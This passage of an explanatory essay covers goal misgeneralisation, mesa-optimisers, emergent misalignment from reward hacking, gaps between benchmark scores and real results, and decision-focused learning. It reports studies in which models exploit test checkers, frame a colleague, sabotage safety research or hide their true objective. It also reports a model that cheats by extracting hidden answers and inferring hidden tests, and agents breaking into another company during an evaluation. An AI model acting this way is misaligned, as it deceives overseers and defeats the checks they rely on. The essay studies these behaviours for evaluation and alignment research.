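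Designers can also change how training weights rare cases. Average reward weights each situation by how often it occurs. If only one CoinRun level in 10,000 had a moved coin, an agent that always runs right would lose less than a thousandth of a point on average, although it could lose all 10 points in such a level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that instead tries to minimise the largest expected regret in any available environment. It proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when an agent comes close to the best average reward, but not when it comes close to the lowest possible worst-case regret. In grid-world tests, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, though they didn't always find the policy the theory calls for. Designers still have to include environments in which the two goals differ, because minimising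 the largest regret won't separate the goals if every available level has its coin at the end.

### Does the agent have a goal?

"Go right" may be only a convenient description of what the CoinRun agent does. Shah and colleagues' definition allows for this, because it counts behaviour as consistent with a goal if the agent performs the corresponding task well, whether or not it represents the goal internally.

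Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, argue that some trained systems may have goals in a stronger sense. They call a system an "optimiser" only if it searches through possible actions or plans for those that rate highly on an objective represented inside it. A network that training produces is a "mesa-optimiser" if it does this kind of search. A trained network can also score well without searching for anything, just as a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle although only its designer searched for a shape that would work.

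A mesa-optimiser gets its objective from training rather than from programmers, and training selects that objective only through the results it produces. If every door in the training mazes is red, an agent that seeks red things scores as well as one that seeks doors. In a building with blue doors, the agent that seeks red things might plan an efficient route to a red fire extinguisher.

Hubinger and colleagues give two main reasons why training might produce such a system. One is that a general method can be more compact than a list of answers, as a procedure for solving any maze can be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze. The other is that search copes well with variety. In their simplified model, training has a fixed amount of effort *P*. It can use this to tune the agent's responses to each of *N* kinds of situation, or it can spend *f*(*x*) on an ability to search, which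 then supplies *x* units of effort in every situation. Each situation gets

(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

Suppose *P* is 1,000 and each unit of search uses 50 of it. With 10 kinds of situation, tuning alone supplies 100 units to each, and every unit of search lowers that by 4. With 100 kinds, tuning alone supplies only 10 units to each, while using all of *P* for search supplies 20. Search is worth building once there are more than 50 kinds.

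The model is built on the assumption that each kind of situation needs a completely different policy, which favours search. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks need not work this way. They thought that when developers use far more computation to train a network than to run it, training would generally produce a collection of finely tuned rules of thumb with no internal objective. Training also proceeds by small improvements, so it may never reach a search procedure that is useless until most of it is in place. The first doubt has weakened since 2019, because reasoning models now use much more computation while they run. But a model can write out a long chain of reasoning without searching for whatever rates highest on some stored objective.

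The CoinRun agents fit the sceptical view fairly well. Each had an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated how much reward would follow. The critic gave high estimates at the end of the level, with no discernible difference when a coin was visible there. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. No single goal accounts for both parts, since the critic's estimates fit a goal of reaching the wall and the actor's moves fit a goal of going right. Langosco and colleagues state that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

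They also propose a formal test that compares how probable a path is if a reward-seeking agent produced it with how probable it is if a fixed rule did. On paths across a small grid, the test gave a probability above 99.9% that a path to the goal's old position came from an agent, and about 7% for a path that mostly wandered. The researchers had generated these paths with simple scripts, so the test can detect behaviour that looks purposeful but can't establish what produced it.

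What the agent has learned to pursue affects which repairs would work. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of the world and a learned estimate of reward. If the estimate is biased, improving the model of the world makes the agent better at reaching the wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues' most extreme case is an agent that understands its training well enough to behave as though it had the intended objective while keeping a different one. More varied training levels would do little to correct this agent because it would pass those too, which an agent with only a habit of running right could not do.

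### Does learning to exploit a metric spread?

A similar ambiguity arises when an agent learns to exploit a faulty metric. Suppose a language model earns a reward whenever its program passes some tests, and it finds a way to pass them without solving the problem. It may have learned that this checker accepts this trick, or it may have learned to cheat whenever cheating would increase its reward. Both earn the same reward, so we can't tell from the training score which it learned.

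"Emergent misalignment" occurs when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many other kinds. An early controlled study by the AI company Anthropic investigated how gaming a metric could develop into more worrying behaviour. Two papers from 2025 reported that bad behaviour spread more widely. *School of Reward Hacks*, by Taylor and colleagues, used mostly trivial tasks with an openly exploitable grading method, such as writing a thank-you note that is scored by counting grateful phrases. Jose and Stastny (2026) cite it in *Shallow Beliefs* as evidence that training on demonstrations of reward hacking can cause emergent misalignment.

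In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told models about possible exploits, either in the prompt or through invented documents added to the training data. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. Jose and Stastny report that the models that learned to exploit these tasks also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious actors and reasoned about harmful goals. Other researchers couldn't check this directly because Anthropic's models and training tasks are private.

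Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the design with open models at the UK AI Security Institute (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). They trained four models, two Olmo 3 and two GPT-OSS, on programming problems with three known weaknesses in the checker. When the prompt described the weaknesses and asked the models not to exploit them, all four still learned to do so under most training settings. When the models knew of the weaknesses only from about 70,000 invented documents, just the two Olmo models learned to exploit them.

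The effect on other behaviour was much less consistent. Golechha and colleagues averaged the rate of bad behaviour over six tests. In one, adapted from Anthropic's work, the model can advance its own position at a trading firm by framing a colleague for misconduct. The table below shows some of the more misaligned runs, and its last column is calculated from their figures.

| Model and source of information | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Average of the other five |
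|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompt | 4.0% | 18% | 1.2% |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 6.4% | 27% | 2.2% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 2.4% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 4.2% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 7B, documents and prompt | 14.8% | 71% | 3.6% |

An equal average gives each test a weight of one sixth, so the 65% in the third row contributes almost 11 of the 12.8 points. The model frames a colleague most of the time and does little else wrong, but someone who read only the average would think it misbehaves moderately on every test. An Olmo 7B comparison model trained with the weaknesses removed also drifted slightly towards bad behaviour, which makes the first document-trained run less clearly significant. With documents and prompt combined, GPT-OSS-120B behaved significantly better than before. For two of the four models,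 the documents alone raised the score before any reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened in Anthropic's experiments.

### The same reward with a different explanation

Jose and Stastny found a more consistent effect in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that it could pass only by exploiting the checker. By the end of training, the models that had learned to exploit the checker did so nearly 100% of the time. They also showed more misalignment on a combined measure, while models that trained without learning the exploit showed no increase.

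Developers prevented the spread with "inoculation prompting", which adds a sentence to the training prompt telling the model that exploiting the tests is acceptable in this case. These models learned to exploit the tests just as thoroughly, but their misalignment scores were much like those of models that had never learned to. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found the same. The reward and the behaviour it rewarded were the same with and without the extra sentence, but the behaviour broke a rule only when the sentence was absent. The reward did not depend on that difference, but the difference seems to have mattered a great deal for what the model learned.

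The remedy may not work everywhere. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from it, and the prompt version that asked most directly for exploits had the highest average rate of bad behaviour. In reply to a reader, they accepted that low rates and wide margins of error make these results hard to interpret.

Jose and Stastny also tested whether they could give the model the reassuring explanation in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then described reward hacking favourably, defended that view in debate and approved more of its own exploits. But after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs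 without the documents. If the documents had no effect, all four runs would score higher than the other five only once in 126 times.

Invented documents could still shape later learning when they linked two things the model hadn't connected before. A model was trained on documents saying that reward hackers prefer to judge actions by their consequences. After it learned to exploit the tests, it gave more answers to ethical questions that judged actions this way. Jose and Stastny suggest that the model already associates reward hacking with bad character, from its original training text, and that the documents were too weak to override that association. They used one model, one training environment and far fewer documents than a large developer could, so a larger effort might override it.

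### Training good character first

Developers could try to prevent the problem by teaching a model firm principles beforehand. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a short constitution, which included rules to be honest, avoid harm and never game an evaluation. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for breaking these rules.

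Without the constitution, a model trained on exploitable coding tasks went from cheating on 3% of the unsolvable problems in one test set to cheating on 38%. Models with the constitution also learned to cheat on coding problems, even when the researchers kept rewarding them for following it on other prompts. But they still cheated less than the original model on the tasks from *School of Reward Hacks*, which involve ordinary writing and are not much like the training tasks. The constitution therefore had more effect on how far the cheating spread than on whether the models learned it.

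In a second experiment, the reward favoured answering harmful requests written in a particular format. After 60 steps of training, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of these requests, compared with 60% for the models with the constitution. After 120 steps, the rates were about equal. A constitution without the rule against harm slowed the change about as much, so the rule didn't cause the delay. Explaining the reasons behind the rules also made little difference. These results come from one fairly small model and may not hold for larger ones with more extensive training.

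### Evidence about goals

These experiments recorded what models did and said in particular tests. They did not observe goals inside the models, and several explanations fit the results. A model that frames a colleague may want influence, may be imitating a dishonest character from its training text, or may have become less inclined to follow rules in general. The uneven results of Golechha and colleagues make a single general aim less likely, since a model set on gaining power would presumably misbehave in more than one or two of the tests. Inoculation prompting provides better evidence that training can change something broader than a trick, because both groups of models learned the tricks and only one behaved badly elsewhere, but it doesn't show whether that broader change is a change in goals.

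A model's own explanations don't settle which goal it learned either. When Khursheed and colleagues' models gave harmful answers, 92% of the time they first reasoned that the rules didn't apply, for example because an improvised blade was "just a small weapon". The figure was 34% for the original model after the same training. The models had apparently learned from the constitution to justify themselves in its terms, even while the reward was training them to break it.

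Researchers sometimes infer a model's goal from how widely its behaviour generalises. Anthropic describes a model that developers deliberately trained to serve the biases of reward models, starting with documents about 52 such biases, and concludes from generalisation tests that the model had internalised this objective. Jose and Stastny's results are a reason to be cautious about such inferences. Their model also passed tests on related tasks and under challenge, but its later learning went in the opposite direction from the belief it stated. The two models were trained differently, though, so the inference could be right for one and wrong for the other.

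A more direct approach is to change only what a model believes about the reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite CoinRun as an example of right outputs for wrong reasons, and propose measuring reward-seeking by training contrasting beliefs into models. If two copies of a model differ only in what they believe earns reward, and they act differently, then the expected reward is guiding their behaviour. Like moving the coin, this creates a case in which seeking reward and doing the intended task lead to different actions. The method depends on the instilled beliefs being deep enough to guide action, and Jose and Stastny's experiment shows that they may not be.

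## How far do scores and results differ in current AI agents?

Most direct measurements of the difference between scores and results come from software, where automated tests score an agent's work with little effort and the people who maintain or use the program later judge it separately. Researchers have also compared scores with results for agents that do AI research and for language models that grade other agents. Some gaps are large, but a few scores matched the results quite well.

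### Passing the tests and getting the code accepted

A programmer who wants to change an open-source project submits the proposed code as a pull request, and the project's maintainers either merge it or ask for revisions. Coding benchmarks usually replace the maintainers with automated tests and count a solution as correct if it passes all of them.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automated test results with human review on 18 tasks from two large projects, which had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of attempts. The researchers reviewed 15 of its pull requests by hand and found none ready to merge. They estimated that the four that had passed the tests would need an average of 26 more minutes of human work each, about a third of the time a person had taken to do the whole task.

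| Fault found in review | Pull requests that failed the tests (11) | Pull requests that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

The tests distinguished working code from broken code, but passing them revealed little about the other four faults. However, four pull requests are too few to estimate rates precisely, and both projects have unusually high standards.

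METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is a larger study that used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 pull requests by AI agents, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The agents used five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

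Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR showed them 47 human solutions that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a 34% acceptance rate became 50%. Before this adjustment, acceptance was 35 percentage points below the test score on average. After it, the gap was still about 24 points, and maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. The adjustment assumes that maintainers never accept a bad solution. If they sometimes do, the true gap is larger than 24 points.

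Some rejections were only about style, but in others the code broke something else or didn't fix the reported problem. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their code after feedback, so METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the faults.

The scores were still informative. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more solutions accepted than its predecessor, and later models increasingly failed on code quality alone rather than failing the tests. In the 2025 study, the agent scored 38% on real tasks of 1.3 hours, close to what METR's benchmark implied, since the same model succeeded on about half of that benchmark's one-hour tasks. One set of tests therefore predicted the result of another fairly well, and the prediction failed only when people reviewed the code. It is unclear whether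 the gap between test scores and acceptance is growing. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but that difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available at release.

### When the tests are wrong

Tests can also reject good work. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers audited 138 problems from the benchmark that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems.

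The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required a particular implementation. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a correct solution with a different function name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three.

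These percentages apply only to hard problems, but 59.4% of the 138 audited is 82, so at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems (about 16%) were flawed. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had earlier estimated the share at between 5% and 10%. If nobody could solve the 82 without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best model had already reached 80.9%, which would leave little room for improvement without that knowledge.

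Some models had information that the problem descriptions didn't give. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model mentioned in its written reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI found that all the leading models it checked could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. A test that every model fails lowers all scores equally, but one that a model can pass only by recalling such details favours some models over others.

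METR's results suggest that the flawed tests distorted scores less than the audit might imply. METR's maintainers also reviewed failed solutions to 27 problems and would have accepted a solution to only one of them. The two findings are compatible because the audit identified tests that could reject correct work, while many of the solutions those tests actually rejected may have been bad for other reasons. The maintainers also required more than a correct fix.

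OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited SWE-bench Pro too, using an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, classed 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken, and a separate review by human engineers classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

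Some of this benchmark's tests were too strict and counted differences that don't matter, such as the name of a function. Some task descriptions left out requirements or pointed to the wrong behaviour. Other tests checked too little and missed differences that matter, so an incomplete solution could pass. The human engineers named incomplete checking as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

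If 27.4% of the tasks were broken, a model could earn at most 72.6 points from sound ones, so at least 7.7 of the top score's 80.3 points came from broken tasks. With the human engineers' figure, the minimum is 14.4 points. Those points could come from incomplete solutions, lucky guesses or memorized answers, and we can't distinguish them from good work by the score alone.

### How to count cheating

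Even with sound tests, evaluators have to decide what to do when an agent passes by cheating. METR (2026) caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. The model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer to one task, and in others it used its intermediate submissions to work out what the hidden tests were.

METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. The result depended on how METR counted the attempts that involved cheating:

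| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

This is a choice of weights. Suppose that a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, fails three and cheats on three. If each cheating attempt earns *w* points, the success rate is

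(4 + 3*w*) / 10

Counting cheating as failure sets *w* at 0 and gives 40%. Counting it as success sets *w* at 1 and gives 70%. Discarding the three attempts gives 4/7, or 57%, the same as setting *w* at 4/7. Discarding them therefore amounts to assuming that the model would have succeeded on those tasks as often as on the ones it attempted honestly, which is doubtful if models cheat mainly when a task is too hard for them.

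A modest change in the success rate can greatly change the time horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. If success falls by 10 percentage points each time tasks double in length, then adding 30 points at every length extends the horizon by three doublings, making it eight times as long. METR also had few long tasks, and discarding the cheating attempts left several of the most informative ones with no data.

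The right weight *w* for a faked success depends on what the score is used for. A manager who wants to delegate work might set *w* below zero, since an honest failure is easier to notice than a faked success. Someone who wants to know what the model is capable of might find zero too low, because the model may have cheated on tasks it could have done properly. Benchmark designers face a similar choice when they decide how to score a model that declines to answer.

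METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond others of its time, but based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says this didn't change its conclusions. METR also says the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate isn't a fixed property of the model.

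Such behaviour can also harm people outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR's investigation suggested that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

### More code, but to what end?

Companies that use coding agents often measure output, for example by counting pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a public target in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

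| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share of pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |
| Median size in lines | 35 | 61 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated AI reviewer | 19% | 84% |

He and colleagues found little sign that developers split their work into smaller pieces, though a target like this gives them an obvious reason to. Pull requests became larger, and the number that added features or fixed bugs grew at least as fast as the total. Developers worked about one more day a month, which explains no more than a fifth of the gain. Output barely changed when the company announced the target, but it rose when each developer began using AI and kept rising with use. In this case, a higher score probably did reflect more work done.

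It is less certain how much of the increase AI caused. The main estimate by He and colleagues is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. Two other methods put the average effect at about 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues expect these methods to understate a gain that grows with use. They regard their results as an upper bound for the industry because the company gave its staff unlimited access to AI tools.

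The count of merged pull requests did not measure how carefully anyone had checked them. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment.

It isn't clear whether this did any harm. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, which suggests that quality didn't collapse. But someone has to notice a fault before reversing the change that caused it, and people were examining less of the code. An indicator can also stay flat despite a large change, as the true reward did when the legal model stopped answering. The number of pull requests that fixed bugs grew 2.6-fold at April 2026 levels of use, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones created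 by AI.

AI-written code may also take more effort to review. At this company, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge, although they didn't go through more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), however, cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8% more rounds when people reviewed AI-generated code. In both cases, people spent some of the time saved in writing code on checking it, and a count of pull requests leaves out that extra checking.

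MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. A company that measured activity would see up to six times the gain of one that measured releases. Downloads are closer than lines of code to what most developers want to achieve, but they are also an imperfect measure. New software can take time to find users, and a program written for one office may be valuable with very few of them.

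### Research without a fixed score

Agents have beaten human experts at some AI research tasks with a fixed score, such as training a small language model as fast as possible, but open-ended research has no such score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in model credit and additional funds for computing. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for a leading conference.

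The agents reviewed literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical fault without help. Most of the twelve collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. Yet the finished papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after weak tests on small datasets, and then presented the failures as findings. Someone who judged the agents by whether their code ran would have thought much better of their research.

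The agents also had access to automated reviewers, which identified many of the same flaws as the human experts but listed the fatal ones alongside many minor ones. The agents treated them all as about equally important, and responded to basic objections by adding caveats instead of changing the research. As with the two message-sorting programs, counting a critical error the same as a routine one made it easy to focus on the less important errors. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

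Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents abandoned attractive claims when the evidence went against them and supplied code to reproduce their results, so an agent can fall well short of its purpose without gaming anything. The study's main weakness is that it covers only two papers. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had similar problems, which makes it less likely that one model or one set of tools caused them.

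In a commercial setting, Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, ran more than 220 experiments over twelve weeks on Amazon's book recommendations. Agents repeatedly changed a system and kept the changes that raised its score. One system sorted millions of books into groups, subgroups and smaller subgroups. Its score was

0.5*L*₁ + 0.3*L*₂ + 0.2*L*₃

where each *L* measures how similar the books in a group are at that level. The agent discovered that it could raise this score simply by allowing more groups, since books in a smaller group tend to be more alike. At the deeper levels, many groups ended up with a single book, which made them useless to a customer who wanted to browse.

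The engineers limited the number of levels and added a measure of whether the groups were usable. After that, none of 15 runs met all three targets for similarity, genre consistency and group size. Chandran and colleagues concluded that the targets conflicted, but the agent kept searching for a solution and never suggested that there might not be one. They call this "metric fixation" and consider it only partly solved.

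Their other system was scored only on how often the six books most similar to one a customer had bought included the customer's actual next purchase. The agents raised this from 3.79% to about 6.9%, a substantial gain. Chandran and colleagues say that metric fixation can't occur here because there is only one metric. That seems wrong, because an agent can fixate on a single metric too, and without a second measurement the engineers would be less likely to notice.

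### Judges that pass failed work

Checking an agent's results directly can be slow or risky. For example, testing a customer-service agent could mean issuing real refunds. Developers often ask a second language model to read a record of what the agent did and judge whether it succeeded. If the agent confidently reports a booking that never went through, the second model may count it as a success.

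Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, measured how often an AI judge passed failed runs on simulated customer-service tasks whose true outcomes they could check in a database. With general instructions, the judge passed 17.3% of failed runs. After they used runs with known outcomes to revise the instructions, it passed 11.5%. The difference is only three runs, and overall agreement with the true outcomes did not improve significantly. The judge and the agent were the same small model, with 7 billion parameters, so these rates may not apply to stronger judges.

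Quinn and colleagues argue that passing a failed run is worse than failing a successful one, because the first can put a broken agent into use while the second usually requires only another attempt. The agent's true success rate also affects how misleading such a judge is. Suppose the judge passes every successful run and 17.3% of failed ones. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time would appear to succeed 83.5% of the time, and about 4% of its approved runs would be failures. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time would appear to succeed 33.8% of the time, and 41% of its approved runs would be failures. The judge's approvals are therefore fairly reliable for good agents but much less so for bad ones, which developers most need to detect.

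Retrying makes false approval more likely. If an agent can't do a task but keeps trying until the judge approves, it has a 53% chance of approval within four attempts, assuming the judge's mistakes are independent. In practice, a judge may make the same mistake about similar attempts, so approval could be less likely for some tasks and almost certain for others.

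## How can a metric be built from consequences and tested against them?

To build a metric from consequences, people start with a decision, find out what each possible error leads to, and only then set its weight. The arithmetic is easy, but it is harder to decide how much rare, serious errors should count and to check afterwards that a higher score goes with better results.

### From a decision to a set of weights

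Suppose the medical practice wants to buy a new program to sort its messages and has three candidates, called Quick, Steady and Careful. The metric only has to put the three in the right order. If the practice could also choose the threshold for marking a message urgent, it would need a metric that compares the programs' probabilities, perhaps the bounded Brier score. If it wanted to train a program on the metric, the weights would have to suit behaviour that none of the three has shown yet.

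Next, the staff list what can happen to a message and who is worse off as a result. A false alarm takes five minutes of a nurse's time. A handover, in which the program passes a message to a nurse with a note of what is uncertain, takes two. An urgent message put in the ordinary pile waits until the next day, which counts as a miss. If the old program never made handovers, the staff could easily forget to list them, and the metric would then give them no weight.

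A nurse reads 1,000 messages independently, and the practice compares her answers with each program's:

| | False alarms | Handovers | Misses | Nurse time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 10 | 0 | 8 | 50 minutes |
| Steady | 30 | 25 | 4 | 200 minutes |
| Careful | 100 | 50 | 1 | 600 minutes |

The remaining cost is that of a miss. One way to elicit it is to ask people how many minutes of nurse time they would give up to prevent one. The practice manager, who is thinking of an annoyed patient phoning again, says 30. A doctor, who is thinking of an infection that gets worse overnight, says 240. If *m* is their answer, the total cost in minutes is

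5 × false alarms + 2 × handovers + *m* × misses

| | Cost if a miss counts as 30 minutes | Cost if a miss counts as 240 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 290 | 1,970 |
| Steady | 320 | 1,160 |
| Careful | 630 | 840 |

The two sets of weights put the programs in exactly opposite orders.

The practice can also use its records to estimate the average harm from a miss, in minutes. Suppose it finds 50 past misses. In 45 of them the patient phoned again, which took 20 minutes, and in 4 the patient needed an extra 60-minute appointment. One patient went to hospital, which the staff count as 6,000 minutes. The average is about 143 minutes, which makes the figure for Careful slightly lower than the one for Steady, at 743 against 771. But that one admission accounts for 84% of the average. If the patient had only phoned again, the average would be 23 minutes and Quick would have the lowest figure.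 The estimate therefore still requires someone to choose the figure of 6,000, and it depends heavily on one event. If the harm from a miss took years to appear, the practice would also need a surrogate or a surrogate index for it.

### Varying the weights

Since the right value of *m* is uncertain, the practice should work out the values at which the ranking changes. Quick ranks first if a miss counts as less than 37.5 minutes, Steady between 37.5 and 133, and Careful above 133. Two people who put the figure at 50 and 120 don't need to agree on it, because both should buy Steady.

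The size of the differences between the options matters as well as their order. If a miss is worth 143 minutes, choosing Steady instead of Careful loses only 28 minutes per 1,000 messages, while choosing Quick loses about 450. So knowing whether a miss is worth more than 37.5 minutes matters more than knowing whether it is worth more than 133.

The counts are uncertain too. If Careful had missed two messages in the trial instead of one, which could easily happen by chance, the boundary between Steady and Careful would move from 133 minutes to 200. A longer trial might help the practice as much as a better estimate of *m*.

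All this assumes that losses can simply be added together. That may be wrong for Careful, because a practice that loses ten hours of nurse time might have to cancel appointments, so losing the tenth hour would do more harm than losing the first. The practice could check whether this changes the order by giving extra weight to nurse time lost above some limit.

### Training a forecast for the decision it serves

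A model can also be trained on the consequences of its predictions. Many organisations first train a model to predict unknown quantities, such as travel times, and then use the predictions to compute the best plan. In *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017) proposed training the model on how well the resulting plan performs instead of on the model's prediction error. Researchers now call this decision-focused learning.

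Suppose a courier can take a ring road, which always takes 55 minutes, or drive through town, where the time depends on how many lanes are closed. The model that predicts the town time has to be a straight line, but the true times follow a curve. The table compares the line that has the lowest squared error with one ten minutes lower.

| Lanes closed | True time through town | Least-squares line | Lower line |
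|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 1 | 35 | 40 | 30 |
| 2 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| 3 | 75 | 80 | 70 |
| 4 | 110 | 100 | 90 |

If all five conditions are equally common, the least-squares line has an average squared error of 70, and the lower line 170. But when two lanes are closed, the least-squares line predicts 60 minutes through town, so the courier takes the ring road and loses five minutes. The lower line leads to the faster route in all five conditions. Its forecast is badly wrong when no lanes are closed, but the courier would drive through town in that case with either line.

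Elmachtoub and Grigas measure this with the SPO loss (after the initials of their title). If *c* is the list of true costs, *ĉ* the list of predicted costs and *w*\*(*ĉ*) the plan that looks best under the predictions, the loss is

(true cost of *w*\*(*ĉ*)) − (true cost of the best plan)

This is the regret from acting on the prediction. In the example, it is five minutes for the least-squares line with two lanes closed and zero in every other case. Ordinary right-or-wrong accuracy is a special case in which there are two options and either mistake causes the same regret.

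The SPO loss is hard to train on because it changes only when the decision does. Lowering the prediction from 60 minutes to 56 doesn't reduce the loss, but lowering it to 54 removes the loss entirely. Training methods that improve a model in small steps therefore can't use the loss to determine which way to adjust it.

The two researchers therefore derived a substitute, SPO+, which is never below the true loss and changes gradually. When the town route is really faster, with true time *t*, predicted time *p* and a known ring-road time *r*, it works out as

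max(0, 2*p* − *t* − *r*)

With two lanes closed, the least-squares prediction gives an SPO+ loss of 120 − 50 − 55 = 15. Each minute taken off the prediction lowers the loss by 2, until it reaches zero at 52.5 minutes. That is halfway between the two true times, so zero loss also requires a small margin of safety. The lower line has zero loss in all five conditions.

A more recent method, *PolyStepOR* (2026), keeps the true decision cost and tries changes large enough to alter the decision. In *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, Lee, Jin and Lee (2026) work out which part of a prediction error affects a decision. Suppose a manager divides a fixed budget among three clinics and overestimates their unit costs by 3, 5 and 1. An overestimate common to all three can't change the division, because the total is fixed. In the simplest version of their result,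 training subtracts the average error of 3 and corrects only the remaining errors of 0, +2 and −2. The result requires decisions that change smoothly and errors small enough that the same limits still bind.

### When decision-focused training helps

The lower line is better only because no straight line fits the data. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that under certain conditions, including costs distributed symmetrically around their average, a model free to make any prediction would learn to predict the average whether it trained on SPO+ or squared error. The choice of loss then doesn't affect the decisions, as with the imitators and planners that could avoid every error.

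Their experiments fit this. They simulated routes across a grid of 40 road segments and trained linear models on 100, 1,000 or 5,000 examples. When the true costs were close to linear, the methods did about equally well, with least squares slightly ahead when the data were noisy. As the true costs became more curved, SPO+ generally did best. Random forests, a more flexible method, caught up with it only at 5,000 examples.

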